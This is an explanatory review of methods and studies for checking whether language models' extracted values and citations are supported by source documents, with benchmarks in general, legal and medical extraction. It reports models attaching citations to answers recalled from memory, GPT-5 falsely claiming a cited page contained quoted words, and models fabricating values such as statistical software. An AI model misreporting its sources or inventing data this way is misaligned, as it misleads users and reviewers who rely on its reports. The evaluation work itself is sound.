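| Collection | Average document, tokens | Passage as share of document | Cost of search | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
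| Qasper | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Natural Questions | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| CUAD | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| PubMedQA | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Lin and colleagues report that BLIP's passages reproduced the answer 100% of the time. This is by design, since BLIP accepts only passages that reproduce the answer. The figure also depends on the verifier model, which was about 94% accurate at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing.

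The other two collections provide a more independent test. They contain questions about large tables of films and restaurants, and the rows needed to answer each question are known. BLIP returned all the needed rows for every one of the 200 questions, and for about 98% of them it returned no others. When models named the rows themselves, they named exactly the right ones for 58% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and type of question.

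Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the usefulness of passages from four documents. BLIP's passages averaged 4.75 out of 5, and retrieved passages averaged 3.1. BLIP scored lower on the police report, at 4.1. One police passage listed "John Smith" (another changed name) as the involved and reporting officer under the heading "Use of force details". The model could name him from this passage, but participants could not tell whether he had used force.

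All these experiments traced answers to single questions. BLIP would need seven questions and seven searches to trace the seven filled entries in the basketball team table separately. The model might also answer a question with a different value from the one it put in the table, and BLIP would then find the passage behind that answer instead of the one behind the table entry.

### When the same answer is wrong

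Reproducing an answer does not show that it is right, because a model can misread the same sentence twice. GPT-4.1-mini mistook "us" for a location in the Crestview text, and it might well do so again if given only the sentence containing that word. The passage would then pass BLIP's test, but a reviewer would see the mistake immediately.

BLIP could help a reader catch the Magic's invented 21 points in the fourth quarter in the same way. If the model took the number from Nikola Vucevic's total, BLIP should return the sentence about Vucevic, which doesn't mention the fourth quarter. This is an advantage over a string search, which would find the 21 and accept it. But BLIP would not flag the entry, so someone has to read the passage.

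A correct answer can also come with the wrong passage. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the question is when a scientific paper was published. One minimal passage gives the right year, but it is the reference-list entry for a different paper. BLIP can look for up to five passages, which raises the cost of the search from about 1.3 to about 1.8 times that of answering the original question. A person must still decide which passages support the answer.

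For some calculated values, a minimal passage explains very little. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a passage containing only the number 3 can reproduce it. Blank entries are even harder to check. If the model leaves the fourth-quarter score blank because the report doesn't give one, it will probably also leave it blank when given no text, so the test can't distinguish a correct blank from a missed value.

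The model could also reproduce a value from an empty passage because it remembers the value from training. That would be a useful warning if the document didn't contain the value. But if the document did state it, BLIP might delete the supporting sentence because the model could answer without it. The entry would still be supported by the document, even if the model had relied on memory.

### Citations attached after the answer

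One way to test whether a model answers from memory is to change the document. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the passages given to a model and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have relied on memory. Models did this in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the researchers could classify, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved by more than a century.

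The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the remembered values, about as often as for values they had taken from the text. An automatic test of whether the passages supported the claims did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of value apart. Measuring how much the answer's probability fell when a passage was removed did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. BLIP checks whether the answer itself changes, but it also relies on deleting text, so it may be similarly unreliable. A reviewer could supplement it by changing "Reyes" to another name in the police report and asking the model again.

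A passage's wording can also determine whether a model cites it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. They then added four words from its answer to a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage. In three collections based on Wikipedia, such additions moved 9% to 15% of citations. This shows that the model can choose a citation by matching words, but not that it ignored the original article when writing the answer. Both studies used small open models, so the rates may differ for the strongest current ones.

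### Stage-Audit and rows recalled from memory

The risk is greater when a model has to find its own sources. Megagon Labs' *Stage-Audit* gives the example of a table of recent Best Picture winners with their directors and box-office earnings. The Wikipedia page for the award lists the films but not all the other details, so the model should look up the missing details on each film's page. It could instead fill in a row from memory and cite the film's page without having used it.

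Shen (2026), in *Stage–Audit*, tries to prevent this by dividing the work between two roles. A curator can add a row only if it links to a page and gives the location of the evidence, such as a section or table. The curator may use memory to decide where to look, but not as evidence. An auditor then applies 12 checks, including whether the cited location supports the row, whether a row appears twice and whether any are missing. The auditor can record problems but can't edit the table, so its findings remain visible. In an example about rivers that cross borders, the auditor finds 31 rows instead of the expected 33, and the curator adds the missing two.

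Shen tested the method with GPT-5.4 on 51 questions, without human approval or repairs. Of these questions, 45 had a list of correct Wikipedia pages. In the table below, precision is the share of proposed pages that were on the list, and recall is the share of listed pages that the model proposed. The last column gives the rows' scores against an answer key.

| Method | Page precision | Page recall | Page F1 | Row F1 |
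|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | | | | 0.619 |
| Every link on the starting page | 0.020 | 0.580 | 0.034 | |
| Plain prompt | 0.356 | 0.384 | 0.334 | 0.588 |
| Stage-Audit | 0.505 | 0.491 | 0.451 | 0.534 |

Stage-Audit found better pages but produced worse rows than memory alone. Shen attributes this to leaving out remembered rows that lack a source. The auditor also rejected every row for eight questions, so each of them scored zero. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, page F1 rose only from 0.311 to 0.319. Repairs made little difference in a separate test on 15 questions.

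The row score compares only the column that identifies each row, such as the river's name, so a row that gives the wrong length for a river could still count as correct. The page score also doesn't show whether the cited section supports the row. The Stage-Audit prompt included advice on finding Wikipedia pages, so the improvement may not come entirely from the citation rule and the audit.

A more basic problem is that the models apparently never opened the pages they cited, since Shen describes the curator and auditor as two prompts and leaves external retrieval to future work. If they didn't, the curator could still have generated a row from memory and then a likely source for it, and the auditor would also have had to judge the citation from memory.

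A model's statement that it has checked a source is weak evidence that it did. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5 accepted a legal citation to page 457 when the correct page was 462, and its response falsely stated that the cited page contained the exact words in question. To enforce Stage-Audit's rule, a program would have to fetch each cited section and give its text to the auditor.

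## Comparing with an answer key: the Structured Output Benchmark

Tracing values to their source passages requires a search and a human reader for every entry. Testing with an answer key takes much less work, because a program can compare thousands of entries with the key in seconds. A large recent example is the Structured Output Benchmark, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2026. Models follow its schemas far more reliably than they match its key, but it is harder to tell how much of that gap comes from unsupported values.

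### Two scores for the same values

Each record in the benchmark consists of a source text, a question, a schema and a key. The texts come from 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 PDF documents and 115 meetings. Singh and colleagues call the PDF records "image" and the meeting records "audio", but every model received them as text transcripts. The scores therefore don't cover mistakes in reading images or recognizing speech.

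In one record, the passages describe Hal Ashby as an American film director and Ciro Ippolito as an Italian one, and the question is whether they have the same nationality. The schema has fields for a list of directors with their names and nationalities, a yes-or-no answer, and a sentence of reasoning.

The main score, value accuracy, is the share of entries in the key that the model reproduces exactly. If *G* is the set of entries in the key, *gₚ* is the key's value for entry *p*, and *vₚ* is the model's value, then

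$$\text{Value accuracy} = \frac{|\{p \in G : v_p = g_p\}|}{|G|}$$

A softer score, which Singh and colleagues call "faithfulness", gives partial credit for shared words:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G}\frac{2\,|W(g_p)\cap W(v_p)|}{|W(g_p)|+|W(v_p)|}$$

*W* stands for the words in a value, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. A missing entry scores zero on both measures.

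Neither formula uses the source text, so "faithfulness" measures overlap with the answer key rather than support in the source. The table below applies both formulas to single values from the paper.

| Key | Model's value | Exact match | Word overlap | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | 0 | 0.57 | No |
| country music artist | American country music artist | 0 | 0.86 | Only in part |
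| ISITEK Project | ISITEK | 0 | 0.67 | Yes, but it is incomplete |
| December 1st | First of December | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| American | United States | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The value "25 to 35" comes from a meeting about a product's target market. It raises the youngest age by ten years, yet it scores higher on word overlap than the correct date or nationality. Exact matching doesn't separate correct values from wrong ones here either, since "15 to 35" would also have scored zero because the key includes the word "years".

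### Results for 21 models

Singh and colleagues tested 21 models, with reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it. The meetings were too long for one model's input, so the meeting results cover 20 models. The averages give more weight to records with complicated schemas.

| Source | Average length, tokens | Best value accuracy | Same model's schema compliance | Highest share of records entirely right |
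|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 919 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| PDF documents | 527 | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Meetings | 7,373 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | under 1% |

A record that breaks the schema scores zero for all its values, even if they are all correct. This affects some of the paper's conclusions, such as Singh and colleagues' claim that 17–31% of values in the Wikipedia records are wrong "despite valid structure". The 31% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B, which broke the schema in 14.2% of those records. Its value accuracy was 69.3% overall, but about 81% in the records that followed the schema (0.693 / 0.858), so about 19% of the values in those records were wrong.

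The same rule helps explain the ranking on PDF documents, where Gemma-4-31B leads by almost 10 percentage points. Gemma's lead comes largely from following the schema, which it did nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it in only 78.6% of records and scored 55.9%. Among records that followed the schema, Gemini's value accuracy was about 71% and Gemma's about 68%. This doesn't show that Gemini reads documents better, because its valid records may have been the easier ones.

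Singh and colleagues work for the company that makes Interfaze-Beta, one of the ranked models, and the public leaderboard, Interfaze's *structured output benchmark*, is on the company's website. Interfaze-Beta came sixth overall, so the ranking does not appear designed to put it first. Still, the paper lists the model's performance among its eight main findings and notes that it beat Phi-4 on PDF documents. The margin was 0.2 percentage points on 209 records, which is too small to show that either model is better.

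Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have had an advantage. It drafted the answer keys for the Wikipedia records, and a human reviewer accepted or edited the drafts. It also checked the keys for all three groups. A key that began as one model's draft could favor that model when the score depends on exact wording.

### How much of the gap is hallucination?

Singh and colleagues describe the gap between schema compliance and value accuracy as hallucination. Some of it must be hallucination, as the "25 to 35" example shows, but the gap also includes differences in wording, which they acknowledge, and several other effects of the scoring.

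One of these is the order of lists. If a model named Ippolito before Ashby, all four names and nationalities would count as wrong. The word-overlap score would not help, since "Hal Ashby" and "Ciro Ippolito" have no words in common. Singh and colleagues defend scoring by position for sequences such as the lines of a receipt, where order matters, but it doesn't matter which director comes first.

Exact matching also marks free text wrong when its wording differs from the key. The directors' schema requires a sentence of reasoning, which two writers are unlikely to phrase identically. A model that got everything else right would match five of six entries, or 83%. Singh and colleagues don't report how many schemas contain such a field. The effect is probably largest for meetings, because their questions often ask for decisions and tasks. One key gives a task as "Write baseline for prototype",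 so "Write a baseline for the prototype" would fail. The best score of 23.7% on meetings therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the values were unsupported.

Omissions can cost far more than the missing value. For Wikipedia records, the paper's formula sets value accuracy to zero unless the list of entries in the output matches the key's list with an F1 of at least 0.95. If a key has ten entries or fewer, leaving out one of them is enough to fail. (Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* describes a milder rule, in which missing entries simply count as wrong.)

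A rough calculation for GLM-4.7 shows how much this could matter. Its value accuracy on Wikipedia records is 17 points short of 100%, and schema failures account for about 3 of those points. In the remaining records, its list of entries matched the key's with an average F1 of about 0.995. If the typical mismatch was one missing entry out of five, about one record in 20 would have scored zero, which would explain about 4 more points. The remaining 10 points or so would come from values that differ from the key.

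Those 10 points could come from very different kinds of mismatch. Singh and colleagues publish seven examples of values that failed the exact match and classify four as genuine errors. Only two of the four add something the source doesn't support. The source contradicts "25 to 35", and the model invented "American" in "American country music artist". In the other two, the model lost detail by shortening a project's name and by giving a processing speed as "a bit more than real time" when the key has "around 30 minutes". The paper doesn't give counts for each kind.

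A fairly small study could estimate how many of GLM-4.7's mismatched values are unsupported. It would compare a random sample of 200 with the source texts and sort them into contradicted, invented and merely reworded. If a fifth were contradicted or invented, about 2% of all the model's values would be unsupported; if four fifths were, about 8% would be. A sample of 200 would give the share of mismatches that are unsupported to within about seven percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish these cases.

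Developers could also use the result to decide what to change. Many contradicted values would suggest that the model misreads the texts, while many invented ones might mean that the schemas require values the texts don't contain. If most of the values were only reworded, developers would need to fix the comparison before changing the model. The ranking could also change, since a model loses points for style when it writes fuller phrases than the answer key.

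### Letting the schema choose the comparison

One remedy is to give each field its own rule for what counts as a match. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) includes these rules in the schema. A year must match exactly, a unit may differ in capitalization, and a reported financial value may be off by 0.1%. A bank's name may have small spelling differences. For a title, a language model decides whether the two versions mean the same thing. A language model also pairs up list items before they are scored, so their order doesn't matter.

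The method also separates failures that value accuracy combines. If the key has a value and the output lacks the field, the program records an omission. If the key has null and the output has a value, it records a hallucination, meaning an invented entry. If both have values but they differ, it records an accuracy error. This is close to the sorting that the Structured Output Benchmark needs, but Ferguson and colleagues don't report how many failures of each kind they found. The labels also depend on the key. A null is reliable only if the annotator searched the whole document, and the credit agreements in Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark average 137 pages.

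Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, worked on 35 PDFs. Only 4.6% of fields passed, but this figure is a poor measure of hallucination because invalid output scores zero here too. Only 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output. One schema for company filings has 369 fields, 84% of the total, and no model returned valid output for it. Two Claude models also scored zero on all the credit agreements because their provider limited PDFs to 100 pages.

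Ferguson and colleagues report that 72.9% of fields in valid outputs passed. By their own counts, however, 844 of the 1,874 schema fields in those outputs passed, which is 45%. The published percentage may use a different denominator. Even the lower figure doesn't mean that 55% of the values were wrong, because a whole list can count as one field. For sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, partly because structural faults counted against a list even when most of the athletes' details were right.

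### Errors in the key itself

Every scoring rule depends on a correct answer key. Singh and colleagues drew five samples of 100 Wikipedia records and estimated that about 3% of the key was still wrong after review. They corrected the errors they found, but most of the 5,000 records were not in those samples. The top five models score within 0.9 percentage points of each other on these records, so a 3% error rate could change their order if the errors affected some models more than others. Ferguson and colleagues had three annotators spend 67.9 hours on their keys but don't report how often the annotators agreed.

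Other datasets appear to be much worse. While testing models, Goh and Mueller noticed that many apparent errors in the output were mistakes in the answer key. They then ran several public datasets through Cleanlab's error-detection software and found serious faults in all of them.

In FIRE, a collection of financial texts, annotators had extracted certain details from some texts but not from equivalent ones. They had also been inconsistent about whether to put place names in the field for locations or the overlapping field for "geopolitical entities". A model that put a country in the wrong field would lose credit even though the text supported the value. Goh and Mueller merged the two fields and dropped five other ambiguous or overlapping ones, such as "Action" and "Sector". They also found errors in a collection of lease contracts and obvious mistakes in a dataset of personal information.

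Their article includes examples but no error counts, so readers can't tell how much the errors would change a model's score. Cleanlab sells software used to find the errors, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Goh and Mueller used leading models and that software to find suspicious entries, so a mistake that the models share with the annotators could easily stay in the corrected key.

### Removing entries that the text doesn't support

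Some keys are wrong because they contain values that may be true but are not in the text, such as the Magic's 21 points in the fourth quarter. In *CT-Eval*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such values from a Chinese dataset. They took articles from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike and used each article's infobox, the summary table beside the text, as the key. Volunteers edit the infoboxes separately from the articles, so the two often don't match.

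Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether 5,000 of the infoboxes contained information missing from their articles. They trained a smaller, cheaper model on the results and used it to filter the rest. This step removed more than half of the original 200,000 article-infobox pairs. For the validation and test sets, three annotators also read each article and deleted unsupported entries from its table. If they disagreed, the whole group decided together.

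To compare datasets, annotators examined 200 samples from each and counted those with at least one unsupported entry in the key.

| Dataset | Average cells per sample | Samples with an unsupported entry |
|---|---|---|
| WikiTableText | 4.3 | 18.8% |
| WikiBio | 4.2 | 8.7% |
| Rotowire | 40.5 | 6.2% |
| E2E (restaurants) | 4.5 | 4.2% |
| CT-Eval, filtered by model only | 11.4 | 6.8% |
| CT-Eval validation set, also cleaned by hand | 10.8 | 1.0% |
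| CT-Eval test set, also cleaned by hand | 10.9 | 1.5% |

The hand-cleaned sets look much better than the part that only a model had filtered, but 1.0% and 1.5% of 200 samples are just two and three cases.

The 6.2% figure for Rotowire is hard to believe. Ahuja and colleagues flagged 7,923 entries in that dataset's test set as hallucinated. Each game has about 40 cells, so even if every cell in an affected game were flagged, those entries would cover nearly 200 games, far more than 6.2% of the test set. Ahuja and colleagues' stricter rule may explain part of the difference. Annotators may also have missed errors when comparing 40 numbers with a report of 1,300 words. Two careful readings of the same dataset can give very different error rates, so anyone who relies on a cleaned answer key should know which rule the cleaners followed.

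### Writing the text from a known table

Another approach starts with a table and has a language model write text from it, so the table serves as the answer key. In *StructText*, Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues (2025) built more than 71,000 examples this way from company filings and tables based on Wikidata, a public database. One model decides which columns belong together and writes a short report for each row.

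This saves the work of filling in a key by hand, but the model can make mistakes when it writes the text. If it leaves out a number, the key contains a value that the text doesn't support, just as Rotowire's does. If it changes a number, an extractor that correctly takes the number from the text will be marked wrong. The paper's illustration seems to include such a change. The table gives Apple's total assets as 3.633E+10, or about $36 billion, but the generated report gives $344 billion. This could be a slip in preparing the illustration, but if the pair is in the dataset, the key is wrong for that text.

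Kashyap and colleagues check the reports by extracting all numbers and dates from the text and comparing them with the table. For company filings, the program found 92.4% of the table's numbers in the text. Either the writer left out the other 7.6%, or the program failed to recognize them. Like TEN's string search, this check doesn't test what a number refers to, so a report that swapped a company's revenue and net income would pass. A language model also rates each report for hallucination on a scale from 1 to 5, and it could detect a swap. The average rating for company filings was 4.90, but an average doesn't show whether a particular number is attached to the right item.

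The check also raises false alarms. One report correctly gave all four dates from its row and then mentioned "fiscal year 2024". No cell contained the year by itself, so the program counted it as an extra date and gave the report a precision of 80%. Kashyap and colleagues suggest improving the dataset by dropping reports with low scores for dates. At a threshold of 90%, this filter would discard that accurate report and keep one that swaps revenue and income.

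Even when the writing is accurate, these texts are easier to check than ordinary documents. Each report describes a single row and little else, so there are few chances to put a number in the wrong place.

### Using the source text when the key is silent

A key can also be incomplete, in which case a model loses credit for finding something the annotator left out. Deng and colleagues deal with this in their scoring instructions. A language-model judge receives the output, the key and the source text. It compares each cell with the key, and if the key has no corresponding information, it compares the cell with the source text instead. Precision is then

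$$\text{Precision} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{conflicting cells}}{\text{all cells in the output}}\right)$$

Recall uses only the key, so extra information can't raise it.

The rule worked as intended on a table of chemical reactions. DeepSeek-R1 added columns for how the chemists isolated and analyzed the products. These columns were not in the answer key, but the judge found their contents in the text and gave the table full marks for precision. The same table got a ROUGE score of 0.41, while a table by GPT-3.5 that wrongly listed a solvent among the reactants got 0.90.

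On a table of house listings, the judge seems to have applied the rule differently. DeepSeek-R1's table included rooms and outdoor features that the key omitted, such as a pantry and a front patio. Deng and colleagues praise the table for capturing more complete information, but the judge counted 6 of its 15 cells as conflicts because the extra details were not in the key, and gave it 60 for precision.

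The instructions may have caused this. In the chemistry table, the additions had their own columns, so they were clearly absent from the key. In the listings, they shared cells with details that the key did contain, and a rule for whole cells doesn't cover a cell that is only partly in the key. Splitting each cell into separate facts, as FActScore does with sentences, would make the instructions clearer.

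Across a sample of outputs, DeepSeek-R1's precision scores correlated at 0.75 with the average ratings of three people. For tables, its scores typically differed from the human scores by about 9 points out of 100. This is accurate enough to compare models over many tables, but a small difference between the scores of two individual tables means little.

The rule also misses unsupported values in the key itself, because the judge checks the source text only when the key has no value to compare. Rotowire's key has a value for the Magic's fourth quarter, so the judge would accept the unsupported 21 without checking the report. Removing the 21 would require checking the key against the text beforehand, as Shi and colleagues' annotators did.

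## People checking extracted values: data from medical and scientific papers

Medical researchers routinely check tables against documents. A systematic review combines all the studies on one question, such as whether exercise prevents falls in older people. The reviewers first copy details of each study, such as the number of participants, the treatment and the outcomes, into an evidence table. Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, counted 117 publications on automating this step.

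People often make mistakes when they extract data from papers. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, collects earlier estimates of the error rate: 34–36% when one person extracts the data, 16–24% when a second person checks the first person's work, and 14–16% when two people work independently. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently.

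### Rules for unclear cases

Studies that test a model on this task usually draw papers at random from a finished review and compare the model's entries with data that two people extracted separately and then reconciled. A third person settles disagreements. The raters also need rules for entries that are not clearly right or wrong, and these rules affect the error rates.

Under one rule, a value calculated from figures in the paper counts as supported. In an example from Gartlehner's talk, the paper gave figures for men but not for women, and Claude calculated the number of women in each group by subtraction.

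Another rule is to count an error and any errors it causes as one. For example, if a model picks the wrong primary outcome for a trial, the time point and the result will be wrong too. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan for a study of 100 trials, uses this rule. Of its 70 fields per trial, 26 depend on another field. The plan also grades errors by severity, from differences that wouldn't affect anyone's reading of the data to major errors that would lead to false conclusions.

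### The same papers with and without a model

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, measured errors in human and AI-assisted data extraction from the same papers. They used six ongoing reviews, with 63 studies and 9,341 entries. For each review, one team extracted the data by hand, while in the other, Claude (versions 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified it. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced an entry compared the two versions and checked the paper where they differed.

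| | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong entries | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but it left more fabricated entries, roughly 75 compared with 47. Claude alone probably produced more than 75, because a person had already checked its work. People also enter values the paper doesn't contain, as the 47 entries from the other method show. With either method, missed data was far more common than fabrication.

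The two versions agreed on 77.2% of entries and differed on 22.8%. Even if no entry was wrong in both versions, their errors would cover only 20% of entries. So for at least 2.8% of entries, the versions differed but neither was counted as wrong, presumably because some fields allow more than one acceptable answer.

The design can also understate errors, because a mistake that both versions share counts as correct if adjudicators open the paper only when the versions differ. The 2026 plan states this rule. If 2% of the agreed entries in Gartlehner and colleagues' study were wrong, each method's error rate would be about 1.5 percentage points higher.

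### What kind of mistake a false value is

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, looked more closely at how models produce false values. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, to extract the population, the study design and one item specific to each review from 30 articles in three reviews, giving 180 extractions. One of the original reviewers compared each extraction with the human data, a researcher from outside that review checked the comparison, and a third person resolved disagreements.

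Seven extractions (4%) contained what the researchers call confabulations. Five included a value that appeared nowhere in the article. Of the other two, one had a real value under the wrong label and one had a calculation based on the wrong numbers. The 4% is a share of extractions, not of individual values, because one extraction could contain several values, such as the participants' age and sex.

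Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, tested the same model on 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. Two researchers each asked the model 22 questions about every paper and sorted the 484 answers into five categories.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Completely correct, or correct with unnecessary extra information | 92.4% |
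| Incomplete, or missing altogether | 2.5% |
| False | 5.2% |

The rules allowed false extra information as long as the answer to the question was right, so the 5.2% may leave out some invented content.

Jensen and colleagues compare the model's 5.2% error rate with human error rates of 17.7% for one extractor and 14.5% for two. The human rates come from a different study of different papers, and the 5.2% excludes incomplete and missing answers. Including them raises the model's rate to 7.6%. Gartlehner and colleagues made a more reliable comparison and found a much smaller difference.

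### When the paper doesn't give the value

For 48 of Jensen and colleagues' 242 questions about particular papers, the right answer was that the paper didn't report the information. (They give this share as 15.5%, but 48 of 242 is 19.8%.) False answers were more common for these questions. A chart shows the difference without exact numbers, but the rate was at most 26% (25 of 96), which assumes that all 25 false answers were to these questions.

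The researchers had tried to prevent made-up answers. In one prompt, they asked the model whether the study had collected data on falls in the laboratory, and requested the details only if it had. The model still made up some answers.

The two sessions also agreed less often when the paper didn't report the information. In these cases, the researchers put both answers to a question in the same category 77.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% when the paper did report it. A measure that corrects for chance agreement was 0.43, compared with 0.98. Asking twice could therefore help find invented entries. But these figures compare categories rather than the answers themselves, so two different false answers would count as agreement. Each researcher also graded answers, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in grading.

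Many tests contain too few absent values to measure this problem. An earlier study of Claude 2 covered 160 entries and found one fabrication, but only three entries were for information that the paper lacked. Gartlehner lists this as a limitation. Every item that Helms Andersen and colleagues asked for was in the article. A model could do well in such a test and still make up values when papers lack them.

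Participant numbers are especially prone to error. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports a test in which Claude got 94.8% of 1,873 items from ten trials right, but only 78.0% of those on the participants' characteristics at the start. The main errors were in participant numbers, especially the number of people excluded before assignment to groups. A trial report may give separate counts for people who were screened, assigned and followed up, so a model can easily take one from the wrong stage. If the report leaves out a count, one from a neighboring stage will look plausible instead.

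In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, Forero and Nieminen (2026) asked free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which statistical software five medical articles had used. Only three of the 20 answers were fully right. Gemini said four of the articles had used SPSS, a common statistics program, and gave a version number each time, but none of them had. Two of the four were narrative reviews that had used no statistical software.

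The researchers gave the chatbots the articles' identification numbers in an online archive and don't indicate that the chatbots had the text, so this probably didn't test extraction. If the chatbots didn't have the text, they should have asked for it, and their errors show what models may guess without a document. For the full study of 1,740 articles, Forero and Nieminen used a program that searches each article's text for the names of statistical packages, with manual checks. They found no software named in almost 9% of the articles, and a model that always supplies a name would get all of those wrong.

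### What a sample without errors can show

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Text-to-Table*, report a much lower rate of invented information in *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models*. Their system reads chemistry papers and writes a review of them, in this case on catalysts that turn propane into propylene. In one step it answers 35 questions about each paper, and in another it extracts 14 properties of the catalysts. A PhD student who specialized in these catalysts checked the results for 25 randomly chosen papers in each step.

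The published rates for the catalyst properties imply that 18 of the 268 extracted values (6.7%) were false. Typically, the number was correct but had the wrong unit or definition, so a string search would accept it. About 16% of the values were false before the system combined five attempts at each one.

The student checked 875 results for the 35 questions and found no false answers. Wu and colleagues conclude with more than 95% confidence that the risk of hallucination in this step is below 0.5%.

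A sample without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If each entry has a probability *p* of being false, the chance of finding no false entries among *n* random ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To get the bound down to 0.5%, a checker needs to find no errors in about 600 entries. With no errors in 875 entries, the bound would be 0.34%, so the sample looks large enough.

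But the published rates imply that for 788 of the 875 results, the paper didn't address the question and the system correctly gave no answer. The system gave a full and correct answer for 50, and for the other 37 it missed relevant content or extracted only part of it. The upper bound depends on which of these results the checker counts.

| What counts as one check | Number without a false answer | 95% upper bound |
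|---|---|---|
| Every question about every paper | 875 | 0.34% |
| Questions that the paper didn't address | 788 | 0.38% |
| Full and correct answers | 50 | 5.8% |
| Papers | 25 | 11% |

Wu and colleagues' own bound of 0.485% is based on the 788 cases, so it is an upper limit on how often the system makes up an answer when the paper has none. (It is higher than 0.38% because they used a two-sided interval.) This is useful evidence on the problem that Jensen and colleagues found, although many of the 788 cases may have been easy, such as a question on a subject the paper never mentions.

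Readers of the finished review see only the answers the system extracted. The sample can't rule out that almost 6% of these are false. Even if all 37 incomplete or missed cases were partial answers with nothing false in them, the upper bound would be 3.4%. The last row matters if errors cluster, for example because a badly scanned paper spoils many answers. The effective sample size would then be closer to the 25 papers than to the 875 results.

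All these bounds assume the student noticed every error. If a checker catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles. A second person independently checking some of the same entries would show roughly how many errors the first one misses.

### Agreement between two models

Having people check hundreds of entries is expensive, so some researchers give the same paper to two models and send only the disagreements to a person. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, report that answers are 94% accurate when two models agree, and that the rate of invented answers falls from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

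*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* used GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract 23 items from papers on prostate cancer trials. The researchers refined their prompts on five papers and tested them on 17 others. When the models disagreed, the researchers gave each model the other's answer and let it revise its own.

| Answers in the test | Number | Accurate | Hallucinated |
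|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo alone | 391 | 89% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 391 | 90% | 2.8% |
| Both models agreed at first | 342 | 94% | 0.25% |
| Both agreed after seeing each other's answers | 25 | 76% | 8.3% |

The drop in hallucination looks real, but its size is uncertain. A rate of 0.25% among 342 answers is about one hallucinated answer. When a sample contains one error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7 divided by the sample size, or 1.4% here.

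The filter works less well against other errors. About 20 of the 342 agreed answers were wrong, and almost all seem to have been omissions, since the agreed answers had a precision of 100% and a recall of 92%. If a person corrected all 49 disagreements (about an eighth of the 391 entries) and accepted everything else, about 5% of all entries would still be wrong, which is half the error rate of either model alone.

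The last row of the table shows the risk of letting the models discuss their answers until they agree. When two models independently give the same answer, it is unlikely to be invented, because both would have to invent the same value. But a model that has seen the other's answer can adopt it even if it is wrong.

Newer models still make many of the same mistakes. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields. Both were wrong on 15 and only partly correct on 28, for example by giving an average without its range.

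GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on between one and two fields (25 × 21 / 384 ≈ 1.4), but both were wrong on 15. Some details are hard for any model to find or interpret, so a second model is most likely to fail where the first one does.

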